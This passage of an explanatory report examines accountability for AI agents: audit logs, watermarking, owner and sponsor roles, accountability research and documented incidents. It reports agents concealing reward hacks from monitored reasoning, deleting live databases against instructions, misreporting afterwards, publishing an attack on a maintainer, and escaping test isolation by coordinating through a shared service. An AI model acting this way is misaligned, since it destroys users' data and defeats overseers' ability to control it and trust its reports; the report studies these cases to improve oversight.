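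Sharif considers a log weaker evidence when the agent keeps it, because the agent could leave out or change entries without anyone outside noticing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz agree that an agent's own records are useful for engineering but cannot settle a dispute with a third party. Separate records offer a partial check on completeness. If the email provider counts 212 messages on a day when the company's log shows 211, someone needs to look for the missing message. The check fails only if both logs have missed the same message, which is less likely when different organisations keep them.

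What an entry can prove also depends on when it was written. An entry made after the email went out can show that it went out, but not that any check took place beforehand. Sharif's format for high-risk systems requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, recording the decision to allow it, and another afterwards, recording the result. Both this format and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture are drafts by individuals, not adopted standards. They were published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet.

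### When the log is missing

When someone pastes an agent's answer into a report or forwards it to another company, the record of which agent wrote which part is often left behind. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to put that information into the text itself, using a form of watermarking for systems in which several agents contribute to one document.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a list of likely ones. The method gives each agent a secret key and slightly biases the agent's choices in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key and looks for points where the best-matching key changes. In tests on arithmetic and school maths problems, the bias made no significant difference to accuracy.

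In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of the text to the right agent. Two language models given only the wording attributed at most 32% correctly, not far above chance. The best method without a watermark reached about 77%, so the watermark gave a useful but fairly modest improvement.

A second, much harder test was to identify which agent had caused a task to fail. With names and turns intact, the watermarked system identified the right agent in 33.1% to 54.2% of cases, depending on how the reviewing model worked through the transcript. When the researchers removed all the names, it was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, roughly half its earlier accuracy. Without a watermark, the same reviewing methods were right in only 0% to 4.2%.

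The results on intact transcripts are more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on logs. When the transcripts named every agent, even the best automated review blamed the wrong one nearly half the time. Automated review found the step where things went wrong in at most about a quarter of cases. A stronger reviewing model might do better, but a complete record does not make the cause obvious.

The method also works only if every agent cooperates in advance. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. The method traces only text. In the email case, it might confirm that the company's agent wrote the message, which nobody disputes, but it could not show which customer records the agent had opened.

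### The agent's explanation

An agent's own account of what happened may be incomplete, because the agent writes it afterwards from whatever remains of the session in its working text. If the software has shortened that text in the meantime, the relevant step may be gone. The agent also doesn't reliably disclose gaps in its own work, as Smyth and colleagues found with file reviews.

Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is of little use in a disputed transaction, where people first want to know who authorised it and within what limits. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, thinks an ordinary chat log is enough for an agent that writes summaries or books meetings, but that better records are necessary once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. This is one adviser's opinion, but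 it is a sensible starting point. By this standard, the email agent would probably need better records once it was allowed to send its drafts.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text looks like better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it during the work, before anyone has complained. How far to trust it depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

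Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

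Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the change in the number of shortcuts, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change.

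Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning is worth keeping because any shortcut it mentions gives an investigator a strong lead. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut proves much less, because a deployer often cannot tell what pressure the developer put on the reasoning or how well the model can control what it writes there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control of this kind, but the test that revealed it did not exist when Google released the model.

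### Twenty thousand entries a day

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each takes 400 actions a day, producing 20,000 log entries. At 30 seconds each, reading one day's entries would take about 167 hours. The company would need 21 people reading for eight hours a day, with no time left to investigate anything they found.

It could read a sample instead. One entry in a hundred comes to 200 entries, which take an hour and 40 minutes to read. But if the agents make one serious mistake that day, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

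Sampling works better for faults that repeat. If a fault affects 20 emails a day, the chance that at least one lands in the day's sample is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. After five days the chance is about 63%, but by then 100 bad emails have gone out. These figures also assume that the reader recognises a bad entry on sight. That is probably optimistic, since Anthropic's testers mostly failed to stop a dangerous command when it appeared in front of them.

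A company can do better by choosing what to read. If 2% of the actions are hard to reverse, such as payments and emails to outsiders, reading all 400 of them takes three hours and 20 minutes. One person could do that, though probably with less care towards the end.

Software can easily check all 20,000 entries for problems that can be identified from the log alone, such as a missing approval or an unknown recipient. It can also detect some harmful combinations of entries by checking a whole session together. None of the three entries in the email log is suspicious alone, but a rule could flag any email to customer A in a session where the agent also opened customer B's record. That rule would catch this leak, but it would also flag many innocent sessions.

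Judgements that do not fit a rule need a second model, and its mistakes take up people's time. With the same 0.4% error rate as Anthropic's live checker, a model reviewing the log would raise about 80 false alarms a day in this company. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 13 hours. The model would probably also miss some real overreach, as the live checker did. The log may also contain text that an attacker planted to mislead the agent, and that text could mislead the reviewing model too.

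Review also comes after the event. Nian and colleagues measure how long it takes to establish that a violation happened, and for a repeated fault, this delay largely determines the damage. If an agent sends 20 bad emails a day, about 20 go out before a nightly check and about 140 before a weekly one. Faster review therefore helps a lot with repeated faults. It also helps with mistakes people can undo, such as a wrong booking or damage to a backed-up file. It can't recall the first leaked email, because the customer may have read it within a minute. Only a limit or an approval before sending could have prevented that disclosure.

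The available counts give only indirect evidence of how much review companies do. Nian and colleagues surveyed research systems and tools and found only two approaches that protected their records against undetected changes. They also reported that a scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds of the 617 involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make a project's logs less trustworthy, but the scan did not cover whether anyone kept or read logs.

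### The privacy cost of a good log

A log that contains everything an investigator might want also contains a lot of private information. To reconstruct the leaked email, the company would have to keep its text and the customer records behind it. The log would then hold a second copy of the leaked data, which everyone who reviews the log could read.

Sharif's format avoids this by storing fingerprints of inputs and outputs instead of the originals. If the customer supplies an exact copy of the text that the agent passed to the email tool, the company can check its fingerprint against the log. But an investigator can't tell from a fingerprint which facts the agent read unless someone has kept the original. The format allows a company to store originals in a separate, restricted system, and most serious investigations would probably need one. Fingerprints also don't fully protect privacy, because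 someone who suspects that one represents a phone number can compute the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches.

Deletion is a further problem because it breaks the chain. Sharif would replace the deleted content with a notice of the deletion and keep the original fingerprint, so that later entries can still be verified. This lets a company honour a customer's request to erase data. A company could also erase an embarrassing entry and give the same reason, although the notice would still show that something had been deleted.

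The people who oversee agents have privacy interests too. Sharif recommends identifying a person who overrides an agent by a role or pseudonym. If the log shows only "support supervisor", the company may not be able to tell who changed the agent's course unless it keeps a separate list of who held that role at the time. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection law and mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible remedies. They do not establish which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

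### Can anyone be held to account without a record?

Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. An auditor can do neither without evidence, so the claim is close to true by definition.

Strict liability is a harder test for the claim. An injured person has to show a harm and its cause, but not that anyone broke a policy or was careless, and the law determines who pays. If such a rule covered agents, the customer whose data leaked could win without the company's log, using the email and the sender's address. The company would have faced a forum and suffered a consequence, which is a large part of what Bovens means by accountability. The claim is therefore too strong as a general statement.

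The email is an easy case because the recipient has evidence of what caused the harm. Suppose instead that the customer's details appear for sale online, and agents at six companies had access to them. The customer can show the harm but not which agent caused it. A company that kept no records might then be safer from liability than one that kept good ones, unless the law counted missing records against it. Dividing damages among a deployer, a developer and the maker of an add-on raises the same difficulty, because each can blame the others.

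Strict liability also does nothing about violations that have not yet hurt anyone. If an agent opens 300 customer records without authority but sends none of them anywhere, nobody has a reason to sue, and a log may be the only evidence. Bovens's definition also requires an explanation, which compensation does not provide. The customer may receive a cheque and never learn why the agent could read the data. The company does have a reason to find out, because under strict liability it will keep paying for the same fault until it does.

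## What changes when one person is named as responsible?

Even a company with good reason to find the fault behind the leaked email needs an employee to look for it. The support team and the engineers may each assume that the other is doing it. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis that EqualAI, an AI governance organisation, ran with senior executives. In the exercise's fictional company, responsibility for oversight "was assumed rather than assigned". The scenario gave that company weak governance to begin with, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. The usual remedy is to name an owner, though that can mean several things.

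### Four things called ownership

| What "owner" can mean | What this owner has | What this owner can do about the leaked email |
|---|---|---|
| A contact in a register | A name next to the agent's | Take the customer's complaint |
| A manager with authority | Power over the agent's permissions | Switch off the email tool |
| A person open to sanction | A job, licence or reputation to lose | Explain the permissions and bear the consequences |
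| A firm that pays damages | Money or insurance | Compensate the customer |

An agent's contact, the person who decides what it can do, and the party that pays for its mistakes are often different. The engineer who registered the email agent may be the contact, the head of support may decide what the agent can do, and the company would pay the customer. Nobody in that arrangement has anything personal at stake. Alternatively, the company could discipline the employee who started the task, even though that employee had no say over the agent's access.

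The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% said security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. Most of these answers identify a department that could receive a complaint, but they don't show that anyone there could change the agent's permissions or would face consequences for leaving them too broad.

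### What an owner needs

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that a person listed on a form cannot oversee an agent effectively without being able to see what it is doing, time to act and a working way to stop it. Those three conditions, plus a forum that questions the owner, are a reasonable test of whether the owner is responsible in more than name.

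For the email agent, visibility means the owner knows that it can open every customer's file and send messages without review. Many owners would have to ask an engineer to find this out, which is fine as long as they ask before launch. Power means the owner can narrow that access or stop the agent without first having to persuade another department. The owner should also be able to refuse the launch.

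The time an owner needs is easier to calculate. Suppose that reviewing one agent's purpose, permissions and recent problems takes half an hour and happens once a quarter. Reviewing forty agents would take 20 hours a quarter, which one person could do alongside other work. Reviewing four hundred would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks out of thirteen.

Four hundred agents is a plausible number. Simform, a consultancy, reports that Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after launch, across tens of thousands of companies. Even if there were 100,000 companies, they would average about 400 agents each. Many of those agents are probably trivial or abandoned, but somebody has to find out which. Microsoft tells customers to expect thousands or perhaps millions of agents and says that "manual oversight isn't possible" at that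 scale. An owner of hundreds of agents therefore has to choose which ones to review closely, and the obvious candidates are those that can spend money, delete data or send messages outside the company.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* deals with the workload partly by dividing it. For each test of a powerful agent, one person owns the programme and another owns the environment. A security lead can stop the run, and an incident lead handles notification, evidence and repair. Before the run, the owners sign a statement of the risks and test the agent's boundary themselves. A small team can combine these roles. Dividing the work gives decisions to people who understand them, but it also creates gaps between the roles, so someone still has to answer for the whole arrangement.

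The forum is the condition organisations can most easily forget, because nothing visibly breaks without one. An owner may have full knowledge and authority yet never be asked why an agent can read the whole customer database. Somebody outside the owner's team has to ask that question, ideally before launch, and be able to reject a poor answer.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Before a company can name a person as responsible for an agent, it needs an entry for the agent in its identity system, the directory that controls what each account can access. Two surveys, which evidently asked different questions, both suggest that many companies have no such entry. One, cited in *AI Identity* (2026), found that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, where respondents could give several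 answers, 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used a shared or generic account and 31% let agents operate under a person's own identity. If five agents share one key, an investigator may not know which of them sent an email, let alone who was responsible for that agent.

Microsoft gives agents their own entries through a product called Entra Agent ID and defines three roles around each agent. The "sponsor" is closer than the "owner" to being the person accountable for the agent's purpose.

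| Role in Entra | Required? | Powers | What the role cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, usually a developer or administrator | No | Change settings and credentials; disable, restart or permanently delete the agent | – |
| Sponsor, usually from the business side | Yes, when someone creates the agent | Disable the agent, delete it reversibly, change its sponsors, request access for it | Change its settings, restart it or restore it |
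| Manager | No | Request access for the agent's user account | Change or delete the agent |

The limit on restarting became explicit only in September 2026, when Entra's documentation stopped listing "enabling" among sponsors' powers. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in the documentation's change log, records the edit. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

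Under this arrangement, a sponsor in the support team can stop the agent on the night of the leaked email without waiting for an engineer. But the sponsor cannot edit the agent's settings to reduce its access while keeping it running. Only a technical owner or an administrator can do that, and Entra does not require an agent to have a technical owner. The sponsor may therefore have to either stop all the agent's useful work or leave the fault in place until morning.

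A complete register can also contain poorly chosen names. When a person creates an agent through an application and doesn't specify a sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor. Simform notes that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, creates an agent's identity before anyone has reviewed or published the agent. Someone who was only trying out an idea can therefore become accountable for an agent without really deciding to accept the role. Entra also accepts some groups as sponsors and gives every member the sponsor's powers. Others can then act when one member is away or ill, but each member may assume that another is paying attention.

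### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's overview says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so that someone is always accountable for the agent. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that without a workflow that sends notifications, the transfer happens silently, the agent keeps its permissions, and "no human actively knows they are now responsible". The register then names a current employee, but in practice nobody is supervising the agent.

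It is also unclear whether the transfer always happens. In its instructions for these workflows, Microsoft lists the transfer to the manager as a task that an administrator adds. Simform concludes that the transfer happens only if a company has set up the workflow and recorded a manager for the person leaving. Simform sells help with this kind of setup, so it benefits when customers worry, but its reading fits the instructions better than the overview does. A company can check by removing a test account that sponsors a test agent.

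Expiry dates are a better safeguard because they work even if nobody is paying attention. An administrator can give an agent access that ends on a certain date. Entra warns the sponsor as the date approaches, and if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. A forgotten agent can then no longer read customer records, whoever the register names. But a useful agent could also fail because its sponsor is on holiday.

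The change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* also describes newer policies in preview, including periodic reconfirmation, minimum numbers of sponsors and an optional rule for inactive agents. The inactivity rule notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. It clears away abandoned drafts but would not catch the more dangerous kind of agent, such as an orphaned email agent that still sends 200 messages a day. Reconfirmation could catch that agent if the person who receives the request checks it instead of just clicking "yes".

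### How many agents have no owner?

Companies had this problem long before language models. A service account is a login for a program, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such accounts often aren't covered by the procedures for staff who join, move or leave. Someone creates one for a project, gives it permanent access to a customer database and forgets about it, leaving an unmonitored route to personal data. An orphaned agent keeps the same kind of access but can also choose new actions to take with it.

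Nobody appears to have published an independent count of orphaned agents. The most widely quoted figures come from a different Cloud Security Alliance survey. The security company Token Security commissioned it, according to The Paypers. Of 418 professionals who answered online in January 2026, 82% said their organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* reports that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, although 68% reported high visibility of their agents.

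These numbers don't measure the share of agents that are orphaned. An agent unknown to the security team may have an attentive owner in the sales department, and a company counts toward the 82% if it has just one unknown agent. Token Security also stands to gain from a high figure. The 21% is more informative, because a company that never formally retires agents will accumulate orphaned ones as its staff change jobs.

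*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that AI governance practitioners feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to stop them, especially agents that could make changes nobody could undo.

### How a name could reduce harm

Naming an owner could prevent harm by making someone more careful before launch. A person who expects to explain the email agent's access has a reason to narrow it, even if broad access would save a day of setup. Naming an owner could also speed up the response to a repeated fault. An owner with a working off switch could stop the agent within minutes of hearing about the fault, whereas a company with no owner might first spend days finding somebody with the authority.

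After a fault, the owner can help with repair. Because they know the agent's purpose, they can work out which other customers were affected, tell them, and decide whether the agent should return with less access. The owner need not be at fault to do this, and an organisation that looks only for someone to punish may lose the help of the person best placed to fix the problem.

The claim about response time is close to common sense, provided that the owner has the necessary power. The claim about care needs evidence, because people who are held responsible might work more carefully, prepare excuses or change nothing. Psychologists have studied these responses for decades, though not with owners of AI agents.

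### What happens when people expect to justify themselves

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental research. A typical experiment compares people who expect to justify their judgements to someone with people who do not. Lerner and Tetlock found no general improvement. Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before they had formed an opinion, and when the audience

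- had views that they did not know,
- wanted accuracy,
- cared about how they reached the decision more than how it turned out,
- was reasonably well informed, and
- had a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it. When they learn that they must justify a decision they have already made, they tend to defend it. Careful thinking can also make judgments worse, because people who expect to explain themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant details along with the relevant ones.

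An agent's owner often works in bad conditions by this standard. The company may name the owner after buying the agent, and the owner may answer only to a manager who wants it running soon. *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. An owner whose manager wants a quick launch might likewise become skilled at arguing that the agent is safe enough.

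A reviewer who did not ask for the agent and has no stake in the launch date would probably do more good. The reviewer should also ask how the owner chose the agent's permissions, since even a reckless choice can go months without causing an accident. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour this focus on process, but warns that the research has blind spots. One plausible risk is that owners learn to produce tidy paperwork.

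Other experiments come closer to testing how people supervise automation. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students watch gauges and a map in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that prompted them to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

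On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it. But the aid made them much worse at noticing its failures, which is a problem for anyone who supervises an agent that usually works.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested accountability as a remedy, again with people using an imperfect aid. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to rely on the aid uncritically than those who did not. This is the most encouraging result for named owners, and it suggests that the benefit depends on what they answer for. If the company judges an owner on how quickly the agent clears its queue, the owner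 might not become more careful about privacy.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in highly automated cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors. But the researchers found that pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

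One possible reason for the difference is that pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, naming an owner would help most where nobody currently feels responsible. A bigger difficulty in applying any of these results is that the participants watched one machine for a short session, whereas an agent's owner supervises from a distance for months and usually isn't watching when something goes wrong. The experiments are better evidence about approvers, who supervise the agent's actions much more closely but tire from repeated requests. They give modest support for expecting owners to take more care before launch, if they learn of the role early and answer to someone well informed and independent.

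### Too many people to blame

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described how computing makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faults in its software, its hardware and the way people had tested and used it all contributed. Nissenbaum argued that when so many people contribute, it may be impossible to find one whose fault explains the harm, and choosing one anyway can be arbitrary.

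Shapira and colleagues faced the same difficulty when one of their test agents deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. They name four candidates for responsibility but do not choose among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, and the developers who had allowed unrestricted commands. The owner neither knew about the deletion nor consented to it, which weakens the case for naming the owner, though that seems the natural choice.

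Contracts tend to simplify responsibility in the provider's favour. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) summarises a study by Treude of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) argues that this made sense when the model was "a sophisticated autocomplete", but fits poorly now that agents plan and deploy changes themselves. Nissenbaum had already complained that software producers kept ownership rights while refusing liability. Providers of coding agents also give away the rights to the output, which makes it easier to argue that the user should answer for it.

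The reply to the many-hands objection is that an owner need not be the only person at fault. The owner can be the person who must explain what happened, get the records from everyone else and see that someone repairs the damage. That role is useful because so many people are involved. A court or an internal inquiry can still divide the blame later.

Naming an owner works well inside one company and less well beyond it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules and those on the open internet with no central authority. As agents cross these boundaries, the organisation that deployed them can apply fewer of the available controls. If a supplier's agent gives the email agent bad data, the email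 agent's owner can stop using the supplier but can't make the supplier fix its agent. The supplier needs to name an owner too, and the two companies need to agree on who answers to whom.

### Blaming someone for the unforeseeable

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns after it is built, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. Society then has to either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

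Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a machine's autonomy does not explain its failures. They point out that when an agent deletes a production database, one person had defined its permissions, another had designed its training and another had authorised its use. Calling the system autonomous draws attention away from those decisions. On this view, the owner of the email agent is responsible for the access that made the email possible, even if they did not foresee that exact email.

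This is a good reply for many agent incidents, because the permissions were usually visible beforehand even if the action was not. But it doesn't cover every case. Suppose an owner gave an agent narrow access, tested it well and had no reason to expect the failure that followed. It still seems reasonable to ask that owner to explain and repair the damage, and to ask the firm to pay. Firing the owner seems unreasonable, and would teach other employees to avoid the role.

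### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can be blamed for a crash without having had control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over. Commentators often cite the safety driver in the fatal 2018 self-driving car crash in Tempe, Arizona, as another example.

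*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed agent systems, people who are "formally responsible but practically powerless". The employee who approved the leaked email could easily become one. The draft looked normal, the request was one of many that day, and somebody else had given the agent its access. Listing this employee as the owner in a register would make that unfair outcome more likely, because the company could then name the employee to the customer.

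The objection therefore applies fully to an owner in the first sense, who is only a contact, but much less to one with the knowledge, power and time described above. To tell the two apart, a forum can ask what the person could have done differently with the authority they had. If the answer is "nothing", the forum should turn to whoever assigned the role or refused the resources. The owner's written warnings, such as a request for narrower access that a manager turned down, then become important evidence. An owner who cannot block a launch should at least be able to record their opposition and pass responsibility to the person who overrules them.

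### Owners who cannot pay

An owner may also have too little money for liability to have much effect on what they do. Suppose a hobbyist has $20,000 in savings and runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. A safeguard that costs $1,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $5,000 of harm a year (0.5% of $1 million). But the hobbyist cannot lose more than $20,000, so the safeguard would reduce their own expected loss by only $100 a year (0.5% of $20,000), and a purely self-interested hobbyist would not buy it.

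Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies to employees too. The person named for the email agent could not compensate thousands of customers after a large leak, and dismissing that person would not compensate them either. The firm has to be liable as well, with insurance if its own assets are too small. Insurers also have a financial reason to ask about an agent's permissions before anything goes wrong, which could make them a useful accountability forum. Small firms and hobbyists may not buy insurance unless required to. In their case, an enforced limit on what the agent can do is more useful than a claim they cannot pay.

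### The operator behind the matplotlib attack

None of this helps if nobody can find the owner. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh could see the agent's account, code and posts, but at first he could not find out who ran it.

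The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and kept it running for six more days.

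The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. There were no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so nobody could check the operator's story. The operator also had an obvious reason to play down any involvement.

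The operator could read what the agent published and could have stopped it at any point, but did not have to answer to anyone. Because the operator was anonymous, public criticism could not be tied to a real name. Matthias's argument does little to excuse this operator. The exact post may have been hard to predict, but letting an opinionated agent publish about strangers without review carried an obvious risk, and by the second day of the dispute the operator could see what the agent had done. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account later went quiet.

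### Tracing an agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such operators. The victim can see what an agent does but not which company's model it uses. The model's vendor has logs linked to customer accounts but cannot tell which session caused the harm. To connect the two, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The vendor then searches its logs for that text within a short period and finds the account that received it.

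In the matplotlib case, GitHub could have posted a reply containing an invented reference code as a canary and asked vendors to search for it. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with codes like this when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can run software that rewrites incoming text and removes unusual codes. The canary for such an operator is a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and tone of a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at that task.

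The method depends on vendors keeping logs and answering requests honestly. Tracing Matplotlib's attacker would also have taken more than one request, because its operator switched among models from several providers so that no single company saw everything. A match leads only to an account, which may have been opened with a stolen card or a false name, and the authority would still need a legal process to identify the customer. The vendor could suspend the account in the meantime, which may help a victim more than learning the customer's name.

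Agents that run a downloaded model on their operator's own machines leave no vendor logs to search. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. It suggests developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable when no owner can be found. An agent that controlled money might conceivably pay compensation, but most have nothing to forfeit. For now, a victim's best hope is that somebody else, such as the site hosting the agent's posts or the bank holding its funds, can cut off the agent's access.

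## What happened in the best-documented incidents?

Scott Shambaugh could not at first find out who ran the agent that attacked him over matplotlib. Other incidents can be traced to a company, so it is possible to ask which limits software enforced, who read the records and when, who answered for the harm, and what changed afterwards. The answers come largely from the companies involved, which know the most about the incidents but also have the biggest stake in how they are described.

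### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business that was using it to build software. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user had told the agent many times to make no change without permission. But no software enforced this limit. The agent had credentials for the live database, and its development work used the same database as the live site.

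An agent can break a freeze like this by doing something that seems harmless, such as running tests. Automated tests often start by clearing a database and filling it with sample data, so running them on the live database destroys customer records. Wang and colleagues built their reconstruction of the incident around this hazard, and its results support the explanation. But they could not see Replit's logs, so they showed only that a shared database can cause this kind of loss, not that it did in SaaStr's session. The agent's task also seemed to require a database change, so it may instead have put the task ahead of the rule.

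Afterwards, the agent misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but this did not establish why it had happened. In one sense the company answered for its agent, since a named person with authority publicly acknowledged the harm. A forum would also have wanted to know who had decided to let a development agent reach live data. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping live credentials away from agents. That limit would have protected SaaStr's database even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

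### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a login problem, decided by itself to fix it, and deleted the company's database in nine seconds. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, and the car rental businesses temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records.

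The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission but, as at Replit, its credentials still allowed the deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for someone reading a log to step in. Requiring approval for deletions, or giving the agent credentials that did not permit them, could have prevented it.

When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what Crane called a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. It said it should have asked first or looked for a non-destructive solution. This is more candid than the Replit agent's report, but it is still an account written afterwards. The list suggests that the rules were in the agent's working text when Crane asked, but does not prove that they were there, or had any influence, when the agent deleted the database.

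Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest copy within reach was about three months old, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later. A copy that the agent cannot delete is a useful limit because it caps the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw.

PocketOS had to answer to its customers, while Crane publicly blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for them. That criticism is fair, but Crane had a reason to emphasise it, because PocketOS had chosen to use the agent. Nearly everything in Mallett's report also comes from Crane. At one point the report describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, although Anthropic supplied only the model. When an incident involves a model developer, an agent developer, a hosting company and a deployer, a careless description can lead readers to blame the wrong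 one.

### Isolated agents that found each other

In the largest documented case, the limits were enforced but still failed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

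The agents had a way round the isolation because they needed to install software packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that they got packages through a shared internal service, using a shared login. Agents left notes for each other in that service and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. The limit on internet access therefore depended on software built mainly to supply packages.

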